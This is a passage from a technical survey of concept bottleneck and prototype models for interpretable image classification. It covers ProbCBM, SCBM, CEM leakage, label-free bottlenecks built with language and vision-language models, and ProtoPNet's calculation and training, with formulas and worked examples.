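A photograph may leave it unclear whether a concept is present. To represent this, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced each concept's vector with a normal distribution over vectors. Their model, ProbCBM, predicts a mean and a variance for every entry of the vector. It then draws sample vectors z and compares each with two learned anchor points, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent":

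p(c = 1 | z) = σ(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖))

Here a is a learned positive number, and the probability rises as z moves closer to z⁺ than to z⁻. The model averages the result over the samples and uses the geometric mean of the variances as its measure of uncertainty about the concept.

The anchor points are the same for every image, so when a user corrects a concept, replacing the sampled vector with an anchor removes any image-specific information the vector carried. In a CEM, the "on" vector that remains after a correction still comes from the image.

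With the same ResNet-18 backbone, ProbCBM identified 71.8% of the CUB birds, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary CBM and 75.9% for CEM. Kim and colleagues attribute CEM's lead to joint training, which lets its vectors represent more than the presence of concepts. Their CEM also had more parameters, 15.6 million against 12.5 million. The distributions contributed little to accuracy. On smaller images, ProbCBM scored 68.0% with them and 67.7% without.

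*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports these three results with the same means and spreads, but labels the CEM figures as IntCEM, a later version of CEM. Its figures are therefore probably not new measurements of any of the three models.

The main benefit of ProbCBM is its estimate of uncertainty. The model was less accurate on test images with higher uncertainty, and covering the centre of a photograph raised the uncertainty more reliably than in a CBM or CEM. But *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) found, in a small set of example images, that ProbCBM often assigned low uncertainty to concepts that were visibly unclear. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that ProbCBM does not solve leakage.

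### Letting one correction update other concepts

ProbCBM gives each concept its own distribution, so correcting one leaves the others unchanged. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model, SCBM, that instead uses one joint distribution for all concepts. SCBM has the same aim as the autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues, but does not need to predict concepts one at a time.

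The SCBM keeps one logit per concept. For each image, it predicts the mean logits μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly the logits vary together. It draws logits from this distribution, turns them into zeros and ones, and passes only those to a linear head. If a user corrects concept i and its logit moves from μᵢ to ηᵢ′, the mean logit of every other concept j becomes:

μⱼ′ = μⱼ + (Σⱼᵢ / Σᵢᵢ)(ηᵢ′ − μᵢ)

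Suppose the model misses that a yellow warbler's primary colour is yellow and also gives "yellow crown" a logit of −1 (a probability of 27%). Let both logits have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 (these numbers are invented). When the user corrects the primary colour, the method moves that concept's logit as far towards "yes" as a 99% confidence region allows, about 2.6 units. The logit for "yellow crown" then rises by about 2.1, raising its probability to about 75% without further input.

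Before any concepts were corrected, the SCBM was about as accurate as the other models. It identified 69.9% of the CUB birds, against 69.6% for CEM, 69.2% for the autoregressive model and 67.7% for an ordinary hard model. The autoregressive model took about 15 times as long as the others to make predictions. The SCBM improved fastest with the first few corrections, but the autoregressive model was as accurate or more accurate once nearly all concepts had been corrected.

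Vandenhirtz and colleagues trained CEM without its random corrections, so that no model in the comparison had interventions during training. This is a reasonable way to compare architectures, but it leaves open whether an SCBM responds better to interventions than a CEM trained as its designers intended. CUB's species-level labels also suit the SCBM, because they make concepts unusually predictable from one another. However, the SCBM's advantage also appeared on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where CLIP had labelled the concepts separately for each image.

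The order of corrections also matters. In the main experiments, the simulated user always corrected the concept whose probability was closest to 0.5. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an earlier selection policy that halved the label error after an average of 12 corrections, compared with 43 in random order. Intervention results from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same selection rule.

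The names of these models can also mislead. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) treats "stochastic" and "probabilistic" CBMs as one method with a diagonal covariance matrix, under which correcting one concept has no effect on the others.

### What the head receives besides the score

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concluded that CEM does not have to trade accuracy against interpretability or effective interventions, arguing that all information reaches the head through vectors trained to represent concepts. Parisini and colleagues argue instead that CEM still faces the trade-off and favours accuracy, because the head uses the vectors and the user sees only the probabilities.

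Suppose a gull and a hawk both receive a displayed score of 1 for "curved beak", but their "on" vectors are (4, 1) and (4, 5). The head can tell the birds apart by the second number. Rounding or correcting the scores would not prevent this, since both are already right. Parisini and colleagues found that this kind of extra information about the label is the main source of CEM's accuracy. They also found that its vectors carry information about other concepts, and traced another form of leakage to the random corrections during training. Saralajew and colleagues later measured how far CEM's predictions on CUB depart from its displayed scores.

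Some of the evidence for CEM can also count against it. Its vectors for "white wings" form separate clusters for birds with and without the feature, as they should. But within each cluster, birds of the same species lie close together, so the vectors also contain information about species.

Linear probes on the 28-concept CEM predicted the other 84 concepts with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the model with unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took this as a sign of more interpretable representations. But on CUB the species determines every concept label, so probes could also predict these concepts from vectors that encode the species.

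Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also introduced a concept alignment score, which measures whether images with similar vectors for a concept also share its label. On CUB, CEM scored 86.1 and the soft CBM 80.8, but an ordinary network never trained on concepts scored 82.1. They suggest that grouping images by class is enough for a high score when concepts belong to particular classes. A high score on CUB is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents its concept and little else.

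### Side channels and their cost

The side channel that Havasi and colleagues added to their hard model consisted of unnamed units, but the term covers any path that carries information to the head outside the named concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, argue that CEM has one too: its displayed scores are the concepts c, and its "on" and "off" vectors are the side channel z. They describe all such models with one formula:

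p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(z | x) p(y | c, z)

The sum runs over all values of c and z. To switch the side channel off, they replace p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every image. The prediction then depends on the image only through the concepts. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of N test images on which the normal prediction y and the prediction without the side channel, ȳ, agree:

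SIS = (1/N) Σ 1[y = ȳ]

A score of 60% means that switching off the side channel changes the prediction for 40% of the images. With 1,000 test images, the paper's bound gives a 95% margin of about 4.3 percentage points, wider than the 2 points in the paper's example.

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on CelebA and on a task that needs no side channel, where the label is the sum of two handwritten digits and the concepts are the digits. To discourage reliance on the side channel, Debot and Marra add a training penalty for disagreement between the two predictions. In a linear model that predicts whether a face is young, the penalty moved most of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair". Accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Models trained with the penalty also responded better to interventions.

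The low scores without the penalty may overstate how much the models depend on their side channels. To switch off vector side channels, Debot and Marra fed in the average vector from the training images, which the head may never have received in training. Models trained with the penalty learned a replacement vector and used it during training, so part of the difference in scores could come from unfamiliar input. The CEM that Debot and Marra tested also differed from the original, with rounded concept scores and a neural network as its head.

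Their results also show a conflict between two kinds of interpretability, being able to follow the head's calculation and being able to understand its inputs. A linear head is easy to follow, but it cannot compute XOR from two concepts unless the side channel supplies "first but not second" and "second but not first" as extra inputs. On the digit task, models with linear heads were accurate only when they relied on the side channel. A neural head could be accurate using the concepts alone, but its calculation is harder to follow.

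### Naming what the vectors contain

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, look for new concepts in the additional information in CEM's vectors. A CEM that has learned "contains vegetables" may also have encoded whether the vegetables are onions or carrots. To find such sub-concepts, they collect a concept's vectors from the training images and split them by whether the model predicts the concept is present. They then train a sparse autoencoder on each group, which is a network that reconstructs each vector from a small number of features. Each feature becomes a candidate sub-concept, and people work out what it means by looking at the images that activate it most.

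The hierarchical model, HiCEM, then learns these sub-concepts explicitly. It builds the "on" vector of "contains vegetables" from the vectors of its sub-concepts, weighted by their probabilities:

ĉ⁺ = Σ p̂ⱼ⁺ ĉⱼ⁺

It builds the "off" vector in the same way from sub-concepts that occur only when the main concept is absent. The probability of the main concept is p̂ = ½(p̂⁺ + 1 − p̂⁻), where p̂⁺ and p̂⁻ are the probabilities of the most likely "on" and "off" sub-concepts. A user can correct either the main concept ("contains vegetables") or a sub-concept ("contains onions"), and Hill and colleagues report that both kinds of correction improve accuracy.

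This gives the user more of the information in the vectors, without anyone labelling the sub-concepts by hand. But HiCEM still passes mixed vectors to its linear head, so two images with identical scores at both levels can receive different labels. In an SCBM, two images with the same sampled concept values always receive the same label, because the head receives only those values, as zeros and ones.

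## Concept bottlenecks built without concept labels

The concept models described so far need training images with labelled concepts, and few datasets have them. Since 2022, researchers have built bottlenecks that use pretrained models to supply the concepts and their scores. A language model can list the concepts for each class, and a vision-language model or an object detector can score them in each image. This extends concept models to datasets as large as ImageNet. But the scoring model can make mistakes, which are hard to notice without human labels.

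### Concept directions in an existing network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a finished classifier and find a direction in its feature space for each concept. For "stripes", they collect 50 pairs of images with and without stripes, compute the backbone's features for them, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector cᵢ perpendicular to the boundary stands for the concept. The example images can come from another dataset, so the training images themselves need no concept labels. (For CUB, the researchers did use the dataset's own labels.)

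The concept score is the length of the features' projection onto that vector, measured in units of the vector's own length:

sᵢ(x) = ⟨b(x), cᵢ⟩ / ‖cᵢ‖²

With invented features (3, 4) and a "stripes" vector (0, 2), the score is 8/4 = 2. As with logits, a user who wants to correct the score has no obvious value to enter for "present".

The head is a linear layer, trained with a penalty on its weights w:

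α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂²

The first term pushes many weights to exactly zero, so there are fewer concepts to read for each class. On a skin-lesion dataset, a head with eight concepts separated benign from malignant cases with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network.

If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, a phrase such as "stripes" can replace the example images, because CLIP's text encoder maps the phrase to a vector in the same space. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of facts like "a cat has whiskers". On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 52.0% with example images to 60.0% with phrases, but the number of concepts also rose, from 170 to 527. A linear probe on the same backbone reached 70.1%.

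To close the remaining gap, they add an optional residual r, a second linear layer that takes the backbone's features directly:

ŷ = h(s(b(x))) + r(b(x))

They train the residual r last, with everything else fixed, so that it corrects only what the concepts get wrong. With the residual, the text version reached 69.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The residual is a side channel like those in the previous section, and most of the recovered accuracy here comes through it rather than through the named concepts.

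### Concepts from a language model

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the need for both example images and a CLIP backbone. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-3, a language model, lists the features that matter most for recognising each class, the things people commonly see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Filters remove phrases that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or to another phrase, or a poor match to the training images according to CLIP.
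3. A linear projection turns the backbone's features into one score per concept. Training adjusts the projection so that these scores follow CLIP's scores for the same images.
4. A sparse linear head predicts the class, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

For the third step, let qᵢ be the list of the projection's scores for concept i over all training images, and pᵢ the list of CLIP's scores. After standardising both lists, training maximises their "cos cubed" similarity:

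sim(qᵢ, pᵢ) = (qᵢ³ · pᵢ³) / (‖qᵢ³‖ ‖pᵢ³‖)

The cube applies to each entry separately. An image two standard deviations above the mean gets an entry of 8, while an image one standard deviation above it keeps an entry of 1, so agreement on the strongest matches counts most. The method drops any concept whose similarity stays below 0.45 on validation images. The trained model runs without CLIP.

The label-free model reached 72.0% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the original network, and 74.3% on CUB, compared with 76.7%. Oikarinen and colleagues give the post-hoc model's accuracy on CUB as 59.6%, almost 15 points lower than their own. Both teams say they took a CUB-trained ResNet-18 from the same public collection, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured only 61.2% for theirs without a concept layer. Each concept model therefore loses only about two points relative to its starting network,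 and the starting networks already differed by about 15 points.

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, use many more phrases. Their method, LaBo, has GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, splits them into short phrases and deletes the class names. It then selects 50 phrases per class, which makes 10,000 for CUB. For each class, the selection looks for a subset C of the candidates S that maximises:

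F(C) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max cos(E_text(c′), E_text(c))

The first sum runs over the selected phrases c and rewards those that single out a few classes. The second runs over all candidates c′ and adds up each candidate's similarity to its closest selected phrase, so it rewards a subset that covers the whole range of descriptions.

To compute D(c), LaBo averages CLIP's score for the phrase over the images of each class and converts the averages into shares p(y | c) that add up to 1:

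D(c) = Σ p(y | c) log p(y | c)

With two classes, a phrase that fits both equally well has shares of 0.5 and 0.5 and a D of −0.69. A phrase with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher D, −0.33, so it is more likely to be selected.

LaBo uses CLIP's scores for the selected phrases directly and trains only the head, a linear layer whose weights pass through a softmax that makes them all positive. Before training, each class gets larger weights for the phrases that GPT-3 wrote about it. LaBo has no residual because Yang and colleagues object that adding one in effect combines the concept model with an ordinary classifier.

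Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo reached 63.4% accuracy with one training image per class, while a linear probe on the same CLIP backbone reached 51.7%. With all training images, LaBo fell slightly behind, at 85.7% against 87.4%. The language model's descriptions evidently help most when there are few images to learn from. Picking phrases at random from the same candidates lowered LaBo's accuracy by 3.8 points with one image per class, but by only 0.7 points with the full training sets.

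Yang and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to select which of the ten images CLIP ranked highest for a concept were described by it. On average, the workers selected 14.1% of the images for LaBo's phrases and 22.5% for randomly chosen phrases. Selecting for coverage and discriminativeness had favoured more specific phrases, which CLIP matched to images less reliably. The low resolution of some datasets made the task harder for both sets of phrases.

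### Asking a detector to find the concept

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, add a check that a concept is visible. They use Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a phrase and returns boxes around matching parts of an image, each with a confidence. A language model first lists concepts for every class. For each training image, the detector then searches for the concepts on the list for that image's class. Concept j gets the label

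oⱼ = 1 if a box for concept j has confidence above a threshold T, and 0 otherwise.

The method discards concepts that get no box in any image and trains a concept layer on the remaining labels. Some training images are crops of a single box, labelled only with that box's concept. This encourages the layer to respond, for example, to the beak rather than the whole bird. A sparse linear head follows the concept layer, and the model runs without the detector at test time.

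The detector does not catch everything. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found that the concepts left for CUB included "a loud caw" and "a trackpad or mouse". They found similar entries in the filtered lists of the label-free model ("a Mohs hardness of 10") and LaBo ("song is a trill").

A more serious problem is that the detector searches only for concepts from the image's own class. If "red crown" is listed for three species, it can be positive only in images of those three, even if other birds have red crowns. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that learning such a concept is nearly the same as learning the class. On CUB, the model came close to the original network's accuracy with only one or two concepts per prediction,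 even when they replaced the concepts with random words. Accuracy dropped substantially once the detector had to search every image for every concept. Labelling this way also takes far more compute, about 300 GPU-days for ImageNet by their estimate.

### Features first, names afterwards

A language model writes its list without access to the backbone, so it can leave out features the backbone uses and include concepts it cannot detect. Some newer methods therefore look for features in the backbone first and name them afterwards. Like HiCEM, they use a sparse autoencoder, which here turns the backbone's features a into a longer list of activations h and then back into an approximation â:

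h = ReLU(Wₑᵀ(a − b_d) + bₑ)

â = W_dᵀh + b_d

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where the second term keeps most entries of h at zero. Ideally, each entry then responds to one recognisable thing.

Discover-then-Name, a 2024 method by Rao and colleagues, trains such an autoencoder on CLIP's image features and uses the activations h as concept scores. According to De Santis and colleagues, it names each entry with the phrase whose CLIP text vector is closest to the direction that the entry adds to the reconstruction. The user therefore cannot choose the concepts in advance.

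De Santis and colleagues treat such a name only as a hypothesis about what an entry responds to. In their method, M-CBM, GPT-4.1 names an entry after seeing ten images that strongly activate it and ten that do not. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images for the named concept, at a cost of about 14 US cents, and a new concept layer is trained on these labels. M-CBM takes its concept scores from this layer and uses the autoencoder only to find candidate concepts.

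On CUB, with heads sparse enough that about five concepts account for 95% of each class score, M-CBM reached 73.7% accuracy and Discover-then-Name at most 48.1%. The difference can't be attributed to the methods alone, because M-CBM used a ResNet-18 already trained on CUB, while Discover-then-Name used general-purpose CLIP backbones, the only kind it supports.

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, also begin with a sparse autoencoder on CLIP features. In their method, PCBM-ReD, a multimodal language model describes the images that activate each entry most, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts. It then rates the candidates, with low ratings for concepts that are not visible, do not help to tell classes apart or describe only the background. From the well-rated candidates, a greedy algorithm selects the set C whose text vectors cⱼ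 can best reconstruct the image vectors zᵢ:

min over C of Σᵢ min over β of ‖zᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼcⱼ‖²

To classify an image, PCBM-ReD writes its vector as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors plus a remainder ε:

z = Σ wⱼcⱼ + ε

The weights wⱼ are the concept scores. The method discards ε and applies a linear layer with weights V and bias d to the sum. Because everything is linear, the class scores are also a weighted sum of the concept scores:

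Vᵀ(Σ wⱼcⱼ) + d = Σ wⱼ(Vᵀcⱼ) + d

PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0% accuracy across LaBo's 11 datasets, compared with 85.7% for LaBo and 87.4% for a linear probe, all with the same CLIP backbone. It can also classify without any training images if V consists of CLIP's text vectors for the class names. In this mode, its accuracy was within about 0.3 points of CLIP's on every dataset.

Such close agreement suggests that the weighted sum preserves nearly everything in the image vector that matters for classification. It does not show that the concept names are right, since any vectors that reconstructed the image vector equally well would give the same accuracy. A concept may also get a large weight because its vector improves the reconstruction, rather than because the concept is visible in the image.

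| Design | Source of concepts | Source of scores | Head | Original backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | Labelled examples or ConceptNet phrases | Projection onto concept vectors | Sparse linear, optional residual | CLIP ResNet-50; ResNet-18 for CUB; Inception for skin lesions |
| Label-free CBM | GPT-3 | Projection trained to match CLIP | Sparse linear | CLIP ResNet-50; ResNet-18 for CUB; ResNet-50 for ImageNet |
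| LaBo | GPT-3, then selection | CLIP | Linear with positive weights | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| VLG-CBM | Language model, then detector | Layer trained on the detector's labels | Sparse linear | CLIP ResNet-50; ResNet-18 for CUB; ResNet-50 for ImageNet |
| Discover-then-Name | Autoencoder on CLIP features | Autoencoder activations | Linear | CLIP |
| M-CBM | Autoencoder on the classifier's features, named by GPT-4.1 | Layer trained on GPT-4.1's labels | Sparse linear | ResNet-18 for CUB; ResNet-50 for others |
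| PCBM-ReD | Autoencoder on CLIP features, named by language models | Weights of the decomposition | Linear | CLIP ViT-L/14 |

LaBo reached 86.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with its usual backbone, but 69.1% when Yang and colleagues used CLIP's ResNet-50 for a fair comparison with the post-hoc model.

### Machine labels against human labels

Debole and colleagues tested how well the supplied concepts match human annotation. They gave LaBo, the label-free model and VLG-CBM the concept lists of three annotated datasets, so all three models used the same concepts, and trained an ordinary CBM on the human labels for comparison. The datasets were CUB, with 112 concepts; CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with 39; and Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated scenes, with 42. The CelebA task was to predict the person's gender, and the Shapes3d task was to predict whether the scene contained a red pill-shaped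 object.

Debole and colleagues first compared the models' labels with human labels. Precision is the share of a model's labels that agree with the human ones, and recall is the share of human labels that the model recovers. On CUB, Grounding DINO reached 97% precision and 90% recall, and CLIP reached 53% and 58%. The best results on CelebA were 69% and 67%, from LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. On Shapes3d, CLIP did best overall with only 32% and 30%, although the concepts were as simple as "red floor". Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes differ too much from the models' training images.

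The prompt for LLaVA named the image's class before asking about a concept. LLaVA's 92% precision on CUB is therefore weak evidence that it recognised the concepts, because CUB's concept labels depend only on the species. Grounding DINO's result may have a similar explanation if it searched only for each species' own concepts, as in the original VLG-CBM.

The trained models often predicted the class well from poor concept scores. On CUB, the label-free model had an F1 score of 0.68 for species, almost equal to the 0.69 of the CBM trained on human labels, but its concept AUC was only 0.25, compared with the CBM's 0.91. VLG-CBM had a higher concept AUC than the label-free model, at 0.79, but a lower F1 score for species, at 0.60. On Shapes3d, the label-free model had an F1 score of 0.96 and a concept AUC of 0.31, while the ordinary CBM scored 0.99 on both.

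The AUC values are best read as a ranking. An average of 0.25, well below guessing, would mean that the scores are reversed, which is implausible for a model that learned from CLIP. The backbones also differed. On CelebA and Shapes3d, the label-free model and VLG-CBM used CLIP, while the ordinary CBM used a ResNet-18. On CUB, all the models except LaBo used a ResNet-18 trained on the same birds, and Debole and colleagues attribute LaBo's F1 score of only 0.27 to this difference in backbone.

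They also measured leakage. They ordered the k concepts from the least to the most correlated with the label and trained two classifiers on the first ℓ of them, one with the true values and one with the predicted scores. If the predicted scores gave a higher F1, they counted the difference as a gap:

LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

Here Z scales the result so that its maximum is 1. On CelebA, leakage was 0.92 for VLG-CBM, 0.53 for the label-free model and 0.41 for the ordinary CBM. It was 0.99 for a bottleneck trained on LLaVA's answers, perhaps because the prompt included the person's gender. On CUB, no model trained on machine labels exceeded 0.02. But CUB's true concept values already identify the species, so predicted scores can do little better, and this measure can miss leakage.

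### High scores for absent concepts

CLIP learned to match whole images with whole captions, so it may give an image a high score for "beak" because the image shows a bird, not because a beak is visible. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three groups of images for each concept: images of a class that typically has the concept, with the concept visible; images of the same class with the concept not visible; and images of a class without the concept.

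On CUB, the average CLIP scores were 15.58, 15.61 and 12.73. The score depended strongly on the class and hardly at all on whether the concept was visible. In half of the comparisons within a class, the images without the concept had the higher average, as expected from guessing. On ImageNet and a dataset of monuments, the figure was 40%. Images in which a part is hidden are often close-ups, and Kazmierczak and colleagues say close-ups can raise the score, so the test may somewhat understate CLIP's ability to detect concepts.

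*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports a similar mismatch. A CLIP-based model classified 75.8% of CUB birds correctly but had a concept accuracy of 24.4%. On a dataset of animals with 85 attributes, the figures were 90.1% and 49.0%. The exact concept accuracy depends on the rule that converts a similarity score into a yes or no.

Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a repair that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. CLIP's image encoder divides the image into patches, and components called attention heads combine information from them. The method splits the CLIP score for a phrase t into contributions from each layer l, head h and patch i, plus a remainder:

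S(x, t) = Σ A_{l,h,i}(t) + ε

It then uses training images in which people have outlined the concepts. Heads whose contributions overlap with the outlines get a larger weight, and the new concept score is the weighted sum of the contributions. This raised the AUC for telling visible from hidden concepts from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB, while classification accuracy fell by less than one point. The new AUCs are still not far above guessing, and outlining the concepts brings back some annotation work these designs were meant to avoid.

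Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead train a small attention module on top of CLIP. Each concept i has a learned query vector qᵢ, which determines how much each patch contributes to that concept's own image vector eᵢ:

αᵢ = softmax(Kqᵢ / √d_k)

eᵢ = Vᵀαᵢ

K and V contain learned projections of the patch features and of CLIP's overall image feature, and d_k is the length of the query. The concept score is the cosine similarity between eᵢ and the concept's text vector. An additional loss raises the scores of "positive" concepts relative to all others:

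L = −log [Σ₊ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sᵢ/τ)]

The upper sum covers only the positive concepts, the lower one covers all of them, and τ controls how strongly the largest scores dominate.

Zhong and colleagues' model attends to individual image patches, which could improve grounding. But its positive concepts are those of the image's class, whether or not they are visible, as with CUB's species-level labels. They report higher accuracy than a linear probe on CLIP, but their model also learns from patch features that the probe does not receive, so the gain may not come from better concepts.

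## Prototype models: ProtoPNet and the designs that followed

Prototype models also work without concept labels. They show the user patches of training images instead of named concepts. This avoids giving a concept the wrong name, but the user has to work out what the patch and the new image have in common. Most designs are variations on ProtoPNet, so this section explains its calculation and training step by step.

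### From distance to class score

ProtoPNet's backbone consists of the convolutional layers of a network such as VGG-19, plus two added layers that set the length of the feature vectors. For every prototype p, the model computes the squared distance to the vector z of each of the feature map's 49 cells and converts it to a similarity:

d² = ‖z − p‖²

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when the two vectors are identical. With ε = 0.0001, the similarities are:

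| d² | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

The similarity falls most steeply at small distances, so one very close match can outweigh several loose ones. With this ε, the score of 6.499 for the woodpecker's head in Chen and colleagues' example corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0014, and the 4.392 for its wing to about 0.012.

The model keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities (max pooling), so a prototype adds the same amount to a class score wherever it matches in the photograph, and whether it matches once or several times.

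The head is a linear layer. Suppose a model has two species with two prototypes each, and a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker gives these distances (all invented):

| Prototype | d² | Similarity | Weight for red-bellied | Weight for red-headed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied, head | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Red-bellied, wing | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Red-headed, head | 0.5 | 1.10 | −0.5 | 1 |
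| Red-headed, wing | 1 | 0.69 | −0.5 | 1 |

The class logits are:

red-bellied: 4.61 + 2.40 − 0.5(1.10 + 0.69) ≈ 6.1

red-headed: 1.10 + 0.69 − 0.5(4.61 + 2.40) ≈ −1.7

The model assigns the red-bellied woodpecker a probability above 99.9%. Its explanation is the four rows of the table, with a picture for each prototype.

### Training and projection

Chen and colleagues train the model in three stages. In the first, they train the backbone and the prototypes together and keep the head's weights fixed at the values in the example: 1 between a prototype and its own class, −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. The loss is:

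L = CE + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for misclassification. The cluster cost, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of an image and any prototype of the image's own class, averaged over the training images. The separation cost, Sep, is the negative of the same quantity, computed for the prototypes of all other classes. For the woodpecker above, Clst is 0.01 and Sep is −0.5. Minimising the loss pulls one patch of each image towards a prototype of its class and pushes all patches away from the prototypes of other classes.

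The cluster cost requires only one close prototype per image, so it does not stop all ten prototypes of a species from matching the head. The separation cost penalises a prototype for matching images of another species, even if both species have the feature. Several later designs each address one of these problems.

The second stage is projection. Chen and colleagues replace each prototype of class k with the nearest feature vector from a training image of that class:

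p ← argmin ‖z − p‖, over all patches z of class-k training images

After this step, a prototype is exactly the feature vector of a real patch, so the model can display that patch without a decoder. But projection changes the similarities, which may change the predictions.

Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct after projection if the prototypes move only a short way and the model was confident enough. The proof assumes that each prototype has zero weight for classes other than its own. With m prototypes per class, the top two logits must differ by at least 2m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where δ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the prototypes may move. The product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the gap must exceed about 13.9, which corresponds to odds of more than a million to one. The theorem therefore covers only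 extremely confident predictions, and for the rest one has to measure accuracy again after projection.

The third stage trains only the head. Chen and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights connecting prototypes to classes other than their own, which drives most of those weights from −0.5 towards zero. In the example, the logits would become 7.0 and 1.8. This is meant to avoid arguments of the form "this is a red-headed woodpecker because it does not look like a red-bellied one". The three stages can be repeated.

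To draw a prototype, ProtoPNet enlarges its similarity map to the size of the training image and takes the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of values. Some prototypes show background. The training patches closest to them usually come from several species, so these prototypes can be found and removed automatically.

Chen and colleagues also combined several ProtoPNets by adding their logits. On uncropped photographs, three models with accuracies of 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% reached 80.8% when combined. The combined model is still a scoring sheet, but with 30 prototypes per species instead of ten. Their best result on cropped photographs, 84.8%, also comes from three combined networks, so it is not comparable with a single model's accuracy.

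### Changing the similarity or the shape

TesNet, a 2021 design, replaces the distance with a dot product, z · p, where every prototype has length 1. If the patch vectors also have length 1, the result is the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the vectors. For a patch vector (3, 4) and a prototype (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 1, the maximum, although the squared distance is 16. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond L2* that if the patch vector isn't scaled to length 1, the score grows with its length. For example, doubling (3, 4) doubles the dot product from 5 to 10.

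TesNet also encourages prototypes to be orthogonal (at right angles to one another). This discourages ten prototypes from settling on the same feature, because identical vectors are as far from orthogonal as possible.

Deformable ProtoPNet, from 2022, also uses cosine similarity and orthogonality. Each prototype in ProtoPNet covers one cell, but a deformable prototype consists of several smaller parts whose positions can shift from image to image, so it can still match a head that is turned or tilted. The prototype's score combines the scores of its parts.

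These changes came with new training settings, so the published accuracies do not isolate the effect of any one of them. The change of similarity measure may matter a great deal, because it was one of the changes behind the original ProtoPNet's high accuracy when Willard and colleagues retuned it.

### Sharing prototypes between classes

If 20 species have a red crown, ProtoPNet needs at least 20 prototypes to use that feature for all of them, and the separation cost penalizes each prototype for matching the other 19 species. ProtoPShare starts from a trained ProtoPNet and merges prototypes step by step, so that several classes share one. ProtoPool instead learns during training which classes share a prototype.

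In ProtoPool, as Schlinge and colleagues describe it, each class has a fixed number of slots, and each slot holds a probability distribution q over the whole pool of prototypes. The slot's score is a weighted sum of the prototypes' scores gᵢ:

g_slot = Σ qᵢ gᵢ

Suppose three prototypes score 4, 1 and 0 on an image, and a slot's distribution over them is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The slot's score is the weighted average, 3.0. At the start of training, random noise in the distributions varies which prototypes each slot uses. The noise then decreases until each distribution puts all its weight on one prototype. In this example, the distribution becomes (1, 0, 0) and the slot's score becomes 4. An extra loss keeps two slots of the same class from using the same prototype.

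ProtoPool also changes the pooling. Instead of the highest similarity, it uses the difference between the highest and the average similarity:

g = max(similarities) − mean(similarities)

A prototype that peaks at 5 on the bird's head and averages 0.5 over the photograph gets 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, while one that peaks at 5 but averages 4 gets 5 − 4 = 1. Subtracting the average favours prototypes that respond to one place over those that respond to the whole bird or to its background.

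Sharing prototypes between classes shortens the list of prototypes but doesn't necessarily make it clearer. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) cites a user study in which ProtoPool's explanations were significantly less interpretable than ProtoPNet's. This may be because a patch from one species is less obvious evidence for another.

### A decision tree and a scoring sheet

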